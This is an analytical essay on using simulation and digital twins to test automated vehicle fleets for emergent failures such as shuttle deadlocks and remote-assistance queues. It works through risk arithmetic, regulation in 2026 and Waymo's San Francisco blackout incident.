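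Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a neural network that steers a simulated car. They used an image generator to change the background, add snow or narrow the lane in the car's camera images, while keeping the lane's direction the same. They expected the network's output to stay nearly the same. If it changed too much, the method predicted a crash.

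Adding snow worked best, predicting 141 of 196 crashes (72%). The best earlier method in the comparison, which flags images unlike those in the training data, predicted 108 (55%). But the snow test also raised false alarms in 15% of normal cases, against 6% for the earlier method. Zhang and colleagues make a misleading comparison when they emphasise that 66% of the snow test's alarms were correct, against 37% for the earlier method, because they counted only 480 normal cases for their method and 2,848 for the earlier one. With 2,848 normal cases and the same error rates, only about 25% of the snow test's alarms would have been correct. The experiment involved only one car and its camera, so it provides no direct evidence about interactions between vehicles.

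The idea does transfer to interactions, and the shuttle's developers could use comparisons such as these:

- Move the entire map one kilometre east. Nothing should change.
- Exchange the identity numbers of two identical shuttles. Their results should be exchanged too.
- Shorten the network delay. The longest wait for an operator should not increase.
- Add one more shuttle. The average journey should lengthen by about as much as it did for the previous one.

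The first two comparisons test the twin. If the shuttle with the lower number always goes first at a narrow gap, the simulator's processing order probably determines which shuttle gives way, and the results may hide a deadlock. The other two comparisons test the system. Suppose the average journey takes 6.0 minutes with eight shuttles, 6.1 with nine, 6.2 with ten and 9.0 with eleven. No vehicle has broken a rule, but the last increase is much larger than the others, which suggests a phase change.

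The two runs in a pair should differ only in the chosen change. If all the actors draw random numbers from one sequence, an extra shuttle will take some of those numbers and alter the behaviour of every pedestrian, so each actor should have its own sequence. Even then, a single pair can be misleading, because a small change may happen to bring two vehicles together at a bad moment. If a change made no difference on average, about half of 200 pairs would get worse by chance, and the number would fall between 86 and 114 in 95% of such experiments. If 130 pairs get worse when the developers shorten the network delay, the result is unlikely to be chance and needs an explanation.

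The expectation may be wrong. Faster messages could let every shuttle notice a power cut at the same moment and ask for help together, whereas slower, more variable messages would have spread the requests out. The increase in the longest wait would then be a real effect, caused by unwanted synchronisation. The increase could instead come from the simulator delivering all messages in one batch at the end of each time step. If so, the wait should change when the developers shorten the step.

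## Judging the safety impact and changing the design

Once the developers have confirmed that two shuttles block each other beside the loading bay, they need to know how serious the problem is. A blocked street is usually a nuisance, but someone could die if an ambulance is waiting behind the shuttles.

### From a behaviour to a risk

The risk depends on how often the situation arises, how often the behaviour then follows, and how bad the outcome is. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) combines these quantities in a method for approving automated vehicles.

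Suppose a city runs 1,000 shuttles for 10 hours a day. Two of them meet beside an occupied loading bay once in every 20,000 vehicle-hours, and 6.1% of these meetings end in a blockage. All the figures are invented. In a year, the city can expect

1,000 × 10 × 365 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 183 meetings

183 × 0.061 ≈ 11 blockages

If one in 50 blockages delays an ambulance long enough to threaten a life, such a delay will happen about once every four and a half years.

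The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the 6.1% comes from 1,000 simulated runs, sampling error alone gives a range of 8 to 14 blockages a year. The frequency of meetings may be much more uncertain. If it is based on only four observed meetings, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times the estimate, which gives 3 to 28 blockages a year. Running more simulations would not narrow this range, because the frequency depends on when real vans make deliveries.

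Myers and Saigol would judge whether a risk is acceptable by having a regulator set the highest tolerable rate for each level of severity. Dividing that rate by the frequency of the situation gives the largest share of cases that may end that badly. Suppose the regulator tolerates one life-threatening outcome per 10 million vehicle-hours from any one kind of situation. With one meeting every 20,000 vehicle-hours, the limit is 20,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.2% of meetings. The shuttles pass because their rate is 0.12% (6.1% ÷ 50). If meetings are actually two and a half times as common, the limit falls to 0.08% and the shuttles fail.

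Testing one situation at a time can keep the number of runs manageable. About 1,500 runs without a life-threatening outcome would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.2%. Common situations are much harder to test. Myers and Saigol consider one that occurs on most journeys and has a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million. A vehicle exactly at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a failure, so a perfect record would not prove it safe. They also calculate that two failures would not prove it unsafe, but their probability of 0.18 is for exactly two failures. The usual test counts two or more, which gives 0.26 and strengthens their point.

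The runs must reflect the real mix of speeds, gaps and weather within the situation, so the developers can't take the failure rate from an automated search, which is designed to find bad combinations.

The severity of collisions needs a separate model. Cavaleri and colleagues found that collisions clustered around relative speeds of 10 and 20 km/h, at shallow angles typical of failed overtaking. Many such collisions between cars would probably damage only the vehicles, although one at 20 km/h involves four times the energy of one at 10 km/h. A collision at the same speed could be much more serious for a cyclist, but the tests with EVITA included no cyclists or pedestrians.

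### How the risk grows with the fleet

Each blockage involves two shuttles, and *n* shuttles form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. A fleet of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, while a fleet of 2,000 has 1,999,000. Doubling the fleet on the same streets should therefore raise the expected number of blockages from 11 to about 44 a year. If the operator sends the second thousand to a similar city instead, the total should only double, to about 22.

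This also means that a small pilot can be falsely reassuring. Fifty shuttles form 1,225 pairs, so they would cause a blockage about once in 37 years. This calculation assumes that the shuttles move independently. If a dispatcher sends them out in groups, they will meet more often, and developers can use the twin to find out how much more.

Moylan's point about identical software concerns simultaneous failures. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic signals while 100 human drivers are approaching junctions, and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping in the middle of one. About five will stop, and more than 12 would be very unusual. Now suppose 100 automated vehicles share software that makes them all stop under conditions found in 5% of power cuts. The average is still five, but in one power cut out of 20, all 100 stop. That could close a district to emergency vehicles, so the developers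 should estimate the largest number of simultaneous failures as well as the yearly average.

Moylan overstates the uniformity a little. The shuttles at the loading bay run the same software, yet 94% of their meetings end without a blockage because their positions, speeds and sensor readings differ. Failures are most likely to coincide when something puts many vehicles in the same situation at once. Shared software also lets a developer correct every vehicle with one update, much faster than anyone could retrain every human driver, but an update can spread a new error just as quickly.

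### Rules for acceptable behaviour

To measure how often a behaviour occurs, testers need rules for recognising it. OmniCAV planned to check each run against a set of safe-behaviour rules, including one that the automated vehicle must not cause an avoidable accident. The team would investigate every violation. If the vehicle met all the rules, the team would confirm that the scenario was valid and had run correctly before using the result as evidence of safety. Violations need the same confirmation, because a simulation artefact can cause one.

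The rule about avoidable accidents is hard to apply when two automated vehicles collide after adjusting to each other. Either might have avoided the collision by braking earlier, so the testers have to decide what each could reasonably have predicted about the other's behaviour.

Moylan considers a simple pass or fail unsuitable because the results of a scenario are complex. For example, a shuttle might overtake a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, overtake with 0.3 metres to spare, or stay behind the cyclist for the whole street. All three runs avoid a collision, but they are not equally good. Moylan points to a more detailed scheme from MUSICC, a UK project that built a library of test scenarios. Myers and Saigol set out the scheme's five criteria, which combine fixed rules with statistical ones.

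| Criterion | Type of rule | What it could detect in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Fixed | Pulling out in front of a cyclist who is riding sensibly |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Statistical | Approaching a blind junction too fast to avoid a driver who jumps the lights |
| Obey traffic rules | Fixed when others behave reasonably, otherwise statistical | Crossing a solid line without a good reason |
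| Leave reasonable safety margins | Statistical | Passing a cyclist 0.3 metres away |
| Be considerate to other road users | Statistical | Blocking the street for three minutes |

A system fails if it breaks a fixed rule even once, because a single breach indicates a flaw in the design. For the statistical rules, testers assign each run a severity level, then compare how often runs reach each level or higher with the regulator's limit for that level. If a limit counted only runs at its own level, a vehicle that too often left too little room could improve its result at that level by colliding instead.

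Myers and Saigol decided against requiring a vehicle to match a model driver in every scenario. A regulator would first have to create and verify that driver, and developers might have to copy its decisions. Their own scheme does not settle the hardest details, including when it is safe to overtake a cyclist and how much risk a regulator should tolerate.

They also argue that automated vehicles should never collide with one another if they all use the same definition of causing a collision. But a shared definition does not help if one shuttle fails to detect the other. It would not prevent the blockage either, since two stationary shuttles are not causing a collision. The fifth criterion would detect the blockage, but it could miss a speed wave that grows only slightly from one car to the next. The developers therefore also need to set limits on their whole-street measurements, such as a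 longest permitted queue.

Another approach is to give each run a graded score. Liu combines measures such as the smallest gap, the time left before a collision and the smoothness of the ride. Average speed is a separate measure, so that a vehicle can't do well by standing still. But in a weighted total, a smooth ride might partly offset a dangerously small gap. It is safer to keep the ban on causing collisions as a fixed rule and use the score to rank the runs that meet it.

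### Hazards with and without a fault

Two standards for road vehicles divide hazards by their cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a brake controller that stops responding. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed. For example, a camera may meet its specification and still be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Moylan's paper and the UK government's guidance for driverless pilots both misprint ISO 21448 as 21488.

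The blockage belongs under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) because both shuttles work as designed. Moylan includes emergent behaviour in SOTIF, but describes the standard mainly in terms of complex sensors, driver assistance and emergency braking. A team that applied it only to each shuttle's sensors could miss the blockage, since both shuttles may detect each other correctly.

Some hazards need both standards, such as the camera dropout described earlier, which stops the shuttles only when they meet. One team may repair the camera while another studies the planners, so somebody has to be responsible for how the two interact.

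### Choosing a remedy

The developers can redesign the shuttle, narrow its ODD, add a run-time monitor or change a procedure. Each remedy can create a new interaction.

| Remedy | Example at the loading bay | Possible new interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The shuttle with the lower identity number goes first | Another company's shuttle does not know the rule, and both move |
| Narrower ODD | Shuttles avoid the street while a van is in the bay | Diverted shuttles meet more often on the next street |
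| Run-time monitor | A separate program stops a shuttle that is about to enter an occupied gap | Both shuttles stop at once, or a driver behind hits one of them |
| Changed procedure | After 20 seconds, a shuttle asks a remote operator for advice | A power cut produces dozens of requests together |

Redesign can remove the cause, but it may alter the shuttle's behaviour everywhere else. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is often quicker, but if this diverts shuttles onto a parallel street and doubles the number there, meetings between shuttles on that street will rise about fourfold.

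For the monitor, Myers and Saigol suggest a "doer/checker" design. A complicated program, the planner, proposes each manoeuvre, and a simpler one, the monitor, enforces a few limits that engineers can verify more easily. This ensures that the vehicle stays within those limits, but it may still drive badly. If the planner keeps proposing a manoeuvre that the monitor rejects, for example, the shuttle may repeatedly edge forward and stop.

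Changing a procedure can be cheap, but the possible changes depend on what the operator is allowed to do. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) limits remote assistance in Britain to advice. An operator could suggest reversing, but the shuttle would have to carry out the manoeuvre itself.

People may also adapt their behaviour when a design changes. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, one respondent warns that human drivers may become more aggressive if automated vehicles seem too cautious. This is one person's prediction, and a twin could test it only if its simulated drivers could become impatient.

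Suppose the developers make each shuttle stop earlier when it sees another coming. In 1,000 new runs, blockages fall from 61 to 4, but three shuttles are hit from behind, which never happened before. At 183 meetings a year, the change would prevent about ten blockages a year and cause about one collision every two years. Total failures have dropped from 61 to 7, but whether this is an improvement depends on how severe the collisions are.

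The developers would miss the collisions if they checked only for blockages, so after any change they should rerun the whole scenario set with all the safety rules. Liu proposes keeping high-risk scenarios in a library for this kind of regression testing, in which testers repeat old tests to see whether a change has made anything worse.

Developers also need to repeat the automated search on the new version, because the original search tuned many of the stored scenarios to the old software. If the shuttle with the new software brakes 0.2 seconds earlier, the same blockage may occur when the other shuttle arrives 0.2 seconds earlier. The stored scenario would pass, and the developers would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

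### From simulation to track to road

OmniCAV's sequence of simulation, controlled site and public roads also lets developers check the twin by testing a particular prediction at each real-world stage.

The track is the most useful place to test for the blockage. The developers can park a van, send two prototypes towards each other and repeat the meeting 100 times, using the twin's mix of speeds and starting positions. If the twin's figure of 6.1% is right, they should see about six blockages. There is only a 0.2% chance that they would see none, so 100 runs without a blockage would be strong evidence that the twin is wrong. A road pilot with 50 shuttles would probably not produce a blockage in decades.

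Road trials are better for measuring behaviour that nobody can stage realistically, such as how often vans use the bay and how long drivers wait before trying to squeeze past. In Britain, developers can start these trials with a safety driver on board. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*, such trials need no permit or approval under the government's code of practice, unless the vehicle needs an exemption from construction and use rules. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* specifies the safety case for trials where someone in the vehicle can intervene immediately.

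A safety driver protects the public but can hide emergent behaviour. If two shuttles hesitate and one driver takes over after five seconds, nobody learns whether the shuttles would have blocked the street. The developers should recreate the moment of each intervention in the twin and let the software continue without the driver.

The developers should also treat each increase in fleet size as a gate. Before each doubling, they can use the twin to predict how many meetings, long waits and simultaneous requests for help will occur. Afterwards, they can compare these predictions with the larger fleet's records.

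### What twin evidence can support

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hawkins and colleagues also use this definition. Moylan expects simulation to provide part of the evidence, alongside road tests. The main advantages of simulation are that testers can repeat a run exactly, sometimes faster than real time, and create situations too dangerous to stage on the road.

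For the shuttles, the claim might be that blockages at the loading bay do not create an unacceptable risk. It would need several kinds of evidence:

- Street surveys and the planned timetable show how often shuttles will meet there.
- The twin and the 100 track runs show how often a meeting ends in a blockage.
- Ambulance records show how much harm a delay could cause.
- A full rerun shows whether the remedy has created other hazards.
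- Records from service show whether the predictions remain accurate.

The twin is most convincing for limited claims, such as that the new software causes fewer blockages than the old in the same runs. It can also show that a dangerous behaviour is possible, if the developers then reproduce it with real vehicles. It cannot rule out other emergent behaviour or, on its own, measure a fleet's fatality rate.

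If the serious outcome is too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting less serious ones, such as reduced safety margins, on the principle that minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. This may work for close passes, but it is less reliable for emergent behaviour, because a fleet may keep excellent margins every day until a power cut stops all of it at once.

### What authorities accept in 2026

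International rules now centre on the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, with a scope that includes passenger and goods vehicles. According to session minutes from March, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers may use virtual tests, but UN News (2026) reports that the tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

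This approach allows for evidence about emergent behaviour, which a fixed list of tests would probably miss. It also depends heavily on which scenarios the manufacturer chooses and how well the assessor can challenge that choice.

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already allows virtual tests under the credibility rules described earlier. National authorities are working out what counts as good driving. The Department for Transport's consultation describes how the Dutch authority, RDW, may assess automated lane-keeping systems. RDW's benchmark is a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

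In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval before sale. UN members drafted a parallel Global Technical Regulation that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that such a regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. A twin that satisfies the UN text therefore does not by itself satisfy a legal requirement in the US.

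Britain's interim scheme for pilots without a safety driver opened to passenger services in May 2026. Applicants must provide a safety case and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also show that any virtual testing was "suitable for its application", which assessors judge with reference to the draft UN regulation. For remote assistance, the Department for Transport asks for evidence about delays, bandwidth and fallback procedures, so the twin's tests of the shuttles' control room would be relevant.

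Operators must report some events within 24 hours of learning of them and others within 30 days. The guidance gives collisions and traffic infractions as examples. A three-minute blockage might be neither, so the shuttle's developers should record blockages even if nobody requires it.

Passenger services also need a permit and the consent of local transport authorities, so a city can ask what will happen as the fleet grows. London's first robotaxi service did not use this route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the service's cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The target for the full system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

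For that system, the Department for Transport proposes to judge vehicles by behaviours such as control, anticipation of hazards and interaction with other road users. It reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles "collectively will be equivalent to careful and competent". Emergent behaviour undermines this inference. Cars that each follow the one in front smoothly can still form a line that amplifies every change of speed, and two shuttles that give way to each other can block a street. The Act requires an annual assessment of how the whole self-driving fleet performs, but this takes place after the vehicles are already on the road.

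## Fleet failures on the road and whether a twin could have shown them first

The effects of a power cut on a large robotaxi fleet emerged in San Francisco when the cars were already on the streets. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area.

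Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that this remote agent sends advice but does not take control of the car, which then usually proceeds.

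Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals went dark at about noon, and for five hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. Waymo does not explain why the surge came at 5 pm. The sun set at about that time, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge.

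### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. That averages nearly two stops per car and adds up to at least 53 hours of standing still. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

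In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals, as some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings therefore doesn't give a failure rate.

Several cars often stopped in the same place. *Fast Company* investigated hundreds of pages of city records. GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of that investigation, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, describes six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking a road at Alamo Square.

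*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes it undercounted because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

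City dispatchers who wanted a car moved called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had phoned Waymo's co-chief executive to ask her to get the cars off the road, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

The surge in requests does not explain every blockage. When the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge, they found a Waymo blocking traffic. That car may have had an ordinary problem that a test of one vehicle could reveal.

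### The help desk as a small model

A model with invented figures shows how a small shortage of agents can stop a large part of a fleet. Suppose an operator has 800 cars. While moving, each car asks for help once every 50 minutes on average, and an agent takes one minute to handle a request. Let *H* be the number of cars stopped for help, including those an agent is helping, and let *a* be the number of agents.

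Each minute, the 800 − *H* moving cars make (800 − *H*) ÷ 50 requests. The agents answer *H* requests a minute if there are enough of them, and *a* if there are not. The number of stopped cars settles when requests arrive as fast as agents answer them:

(800 − *H*) ÷ 50 = the smaller of *H* and *a*

With 20 agents, every request gets an immediate answer, so (800 − *H*) ÷ 50 = *H*. This gives *H* = 800 ÷ 51, or about 16 stopped cars, each waiting one minute. Real requests arrive unevenly, so a car would sometimes wait for a free agent, but the average extra delay would be only a few seconds.

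With 12 agents, the desk can answer only 12 requests a minute. Requests arrive at that rate when (800 − *H*) ÷ 50 = 12, so 600 cars are moving and *H* is 200. Each stopped car waits 200 ÷ 12, or about 17 minutes. Losing 40% of the agents has increased the number of stopped cars more than twelvefold.

The trouble in San Francisco began with extra requests, not missing agents. The model produces a similar queue when there are extra requests or when a poor phone connection makes each request take longer.

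| Change | Agents | A moving car asks every | Time per request | Cars stopped | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 minutes | 1 minute | 16 | 1 minute |
| Fewer agents | 12 | 50 minutes | 1 minute | 200 | 17 minutes |
| More requests | 20 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Slower connection | 20 | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Fewer agents, and congestion that prompts more requests | 12 | 40 minutes | 1 minute | 320 | 27 minutes |

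Testing one car would never reveal this. With 12 agents, a single car would ask for help every 50 minutes and get an answer in one minute. Repeating the test 10,000 times would give the same result, because all 12 agents would be free every time. A modest fleet would also look fine, since 12 agents can keep up with about 600 cars.

Waymo's explanation fits this pattern. The company says that it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, that they worked during smaller outages, and that it is now refining them to match its current scale. Such a queue is emergent by Kopetz and colleagues' definition, because no car or agent working alone could produce one. Waymo has not published enough data to show how many of the 1,593 stops the queue caused.

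The queue also takes time to form, so a 20-second simulation would miss it. If the desk drops from 20 agents to 12, the number of stopped cars rises from 16 to about 34 after five minutes, 100 after half an hour and 145 after an hour. The queue is slow to clear too, taking about half an hour if all 20 agents come back when 200 cars have stopped. This slow recovery may partly explain why San Francisco received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars on their way to a depot or a parking space still had to cross dark junctions.

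A spreadsheet can solve this equation, so finding the queue did not require a digital twin. The important step was to include a limited number of agents. A twin can add what the equation leaves out, such as which junctions the stopped cars block, how many more requests the resulting congestion causes, and whether an ambulance can get past.

An operator could also check the model cheaply with real cars by running a small pilot with the same ratio of cars to agents. Twelve agents for 800 cars is one agent for about 67. With 67 cars and one agent, about 17 cars should be waiting at any time, again for about 17 minutes each. A pilot with a full help desk for a handful of cars would not test this ratio.

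Nobody outside Waymo can currently fit the model to the blackout. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say at the hearing how many remote agents the company has for its fleet or how long the disabled cars obstructed traffic.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. In the model, an alert after five minutes would come when 34 cars had stopped rather than 200.

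Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they request remote assistance less often. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If this halved the requests in the model, 12 agents would be enough and only about eight cars would be stopped at a time.

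This fix makes the whole fleet depend on one message. If the blackout also disrupts the mobile network, some cars may receive the message late and keep requesting help over the same poor connection.

### Other fleet incidents

The table covers four later or less well-documented incidents, using the same questions. The classifications are judgements based on press and campaign reports, because no operator has published the logs that would settle them.

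| Incident | Emergent or common fault? | What a twin needed to include | Could developers have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridlock after fireworks, July 2026 | Probably some of each | Holiday traffic, road closures, tow trucks, batteries | Yes, apart from the exact closures |
| Standoff between three Waymos | Possibly emergent | Several copies of the same car | Yes |
| Cars in closed roadworks, 2026 | Probably a common fault | Road crews and temporary closures | Yes |
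| Cars stuck in floods, November 2026 | Probably a common limit | Standing water and the fleet's response to a storm | Yes |

The gridlock happened on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes long queues of Waymos in the nearby Presidio, some blocking the road or stuck in a roundabout. Several ran out of battery power, and crews had to tow them. Waymo said unplanned road closures had contributed. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives no exact count beyond "dozens" of stranded cars, and not all of them lost power.

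*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. A flat battery is an ordinary limit of one car, but the incident suggests a loop in which a jam drains a battery, the dead car makes the jam worse, and the cars behind it idle for longer, which drains their batteries too.

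Suppose 40 robotaxis are stuck in a jam with between 0 and 40 kilowatt-hours left, spread evenly, and each uses 2.5 kilowatts while standing. One car will run out of charge every 24 minutes. If a tow truck needs 15 minutes to remove each dead car, it can clear one before the next dies. If the truck needs an hour because it is in the same jam, dead cars accumulate. Developers would find this only if the twin tracked battery charge and ran for several hours. Many driving tests do neither, since battery charge hardly changes in a 20-second encounter.

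The holiday and the fireworks were on the calendar, so a long jam was a reasonable scenario to test. Nobody could have listed the unplanned closures in advance, but developers could have closed a few random streets in each run.

The standoff is the closest of these incidents to the collision that Cavaleri and colleagues produced in simulation. A video published with Wang's report shows three Waymos blocking a residential street in San Francisco. Two appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it detected them. If the first two were adjusting to each other, a twin would have needed at least two copies of the driving software to show the collision. If one failed to detect the other, a test with a parked car might have been enough. The video alone doesn't show which happened. In either case, Waymo's developers could have included such an encounter in a twin, because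 any company that plans a fleet knows its cars will meet.

The roadworks case looks more like a common fault. Hatlestad writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) that Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Three of its cars later entered an active closure on US Route 101, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. Hatlestad campaigns against car dependence and does not give a technical cause.

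Simulating one Waymo with no others nearby would show whether the problem occurs only when several are together. Roadworks are common, so developers had good reason to test the cars around them.

During heavy rain on 18 November 2026, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and flooding disabled another elsewhere in the city. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports Waymo's statement that it had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo then paused the service at about 11 am. Only two stuck cars are on record, and there is no sign that the help desk was overloaded. Reducing the fleet early may have helped, but nobody has shown what would have happened with every car on the road. A twin could test this by running the same storm with the full fleet and with the reduced one.

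### The hindsight objection

The system missing from a simulation is easier to identify after a failure than before it. The day after the blackout, Morgan Clendaniel, an editor at *Fast Company*, called it "a predictable scenario" that Waymo should have planned for, according to Common Dreams. Waymo describes the outage as a novel challenge. Before the blackout, its engineers could have imagined hundreds of other problems, from a burst water main to a marathon, and nobody now asks why they didn't simulate the ones that never happened. The inclusion test for choosing which systems to model may also benefit from hindsight, because it was devised after the blackout it would have caught.

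However, developers can list a fleet's shared services before anything fails. For a robotaxi fleet, the list would include electricity, traffic signals, the mobile network, satellite positioning, remote agents, depots and tow trucks. Developers can then switch off or slow down each one in the twin, without having to guess which will fail first. Ten services would take ten experiments, and failing every pair would take another 45, far fewer than the number of possible street scenes.

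Developers should also trace which services depend on each other. The San Francisco outage affected Waymo's own facilities as well as the signals, so the company began recalling cars to its depot at about 3 pm. Developers who simulated only the signal failure would have missed this extra movement of cars.

Evidence from before the blackout also suggests that the danger was foreseeable. Waymo had designed its cars to ask for confirmation sometimes at dark signals, and had seen them do so in smaller outages. It knew how many agents it employed and how fast its fleet was growing. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. KQED radio presenter Alexis Madrigal said that the substation appeared to have had problems several times over the last few decades.

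These facts make a queue for the agents foreseeable, but not its size. Before the blackout, Waymo may not have known how often its cars would request help in a large outage after dark. Developers can deal with this uncertainty by finding the request rate above which a queue forms, then judging whether a blackout could plausibly push the rate past it. In the model with 20 agents, that rate is about one request per moving car every 39 minutes. A car that crosses a dark junction every few minutes would exceed it by requesting help at only a small share of those junctions.

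A list of shared services would not have revealed two cars misreading each other in a quiet street, since they depend on no common service. It would also produce many alarming results, and a company with limited time would have to decide which ones to fix. The blackout would have been a good candidate because the remedies took fairly little work, and Waymo had the alert and the region marker in place within six weeks.

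The disagreement affects what regulators should ask for. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address. SFMTA replied that widespread power and communications failures will happen whether or not companies call them "edge cases". It wants operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with city agencies and update them as the fleets grow. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), arguing that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

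A twin could supply part of that proof, because nobody can stage an earthquake for a test. It could simulate blocked roads, power and phone outages, and fire engines trying to get through the stopped traffic. The results would depend on guesses about the damage, so they would be better for comparing emergency plans than for predicting how long one ambulance would take.

Waymo's fleet has grown since the blackout. Cyprus Mail reported more than 2,500 vehicles in early January 2026, and GSMinfo now reports more than 4,000 in 15 American cities. Waymo would need about 60% more agents to keep the same ratio of agents to vehicles, though it could manage with fewer if each car needed help less often.

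### Discoveries before deployment

The incidents show that a twin could have revealed some fleet failures. However, none of the experiments described earlier documents a team finding such a failure in simulation, confirming it with real equipment and correcting it before release. Lee and colleagues' study of the ACAS X prototypes comes closest, but the team did not reproduce the near collisions in flight.

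Public records are a poor guide to how often companies find such problems in simulation. A problem caught in time causes no incident on the road for newspapers to report or regulators to investigate, and the company may prefer not to disclose how close it came to releasing a dangerous design. Failures on the road are much harder to hide, so incident reports will make simulation look less effective than it is.

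The same secrecy makes it impossible to credit a company with undisclosed discoveries. Waymo does not say, in its December account or its answer to the regulator about the outage, whether it had simulated a large blackout with a realistic number of agents. If it had not, the blackout shows only that an untested interaction caused trouble. It would be more worrying if Waymo had run such a simulation and its twin had missed the problem.

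An operator could produce better public evidence by giving the regulator its twin's forecasts before each expansion, such as the longest wait for a remote agent if a third of the signals fail. The next outage would test that forecast. An on-road exercise of the kind SFMTA has requested would also test it, if the operator limited the number of agents on duty and the city switched off a few signals.
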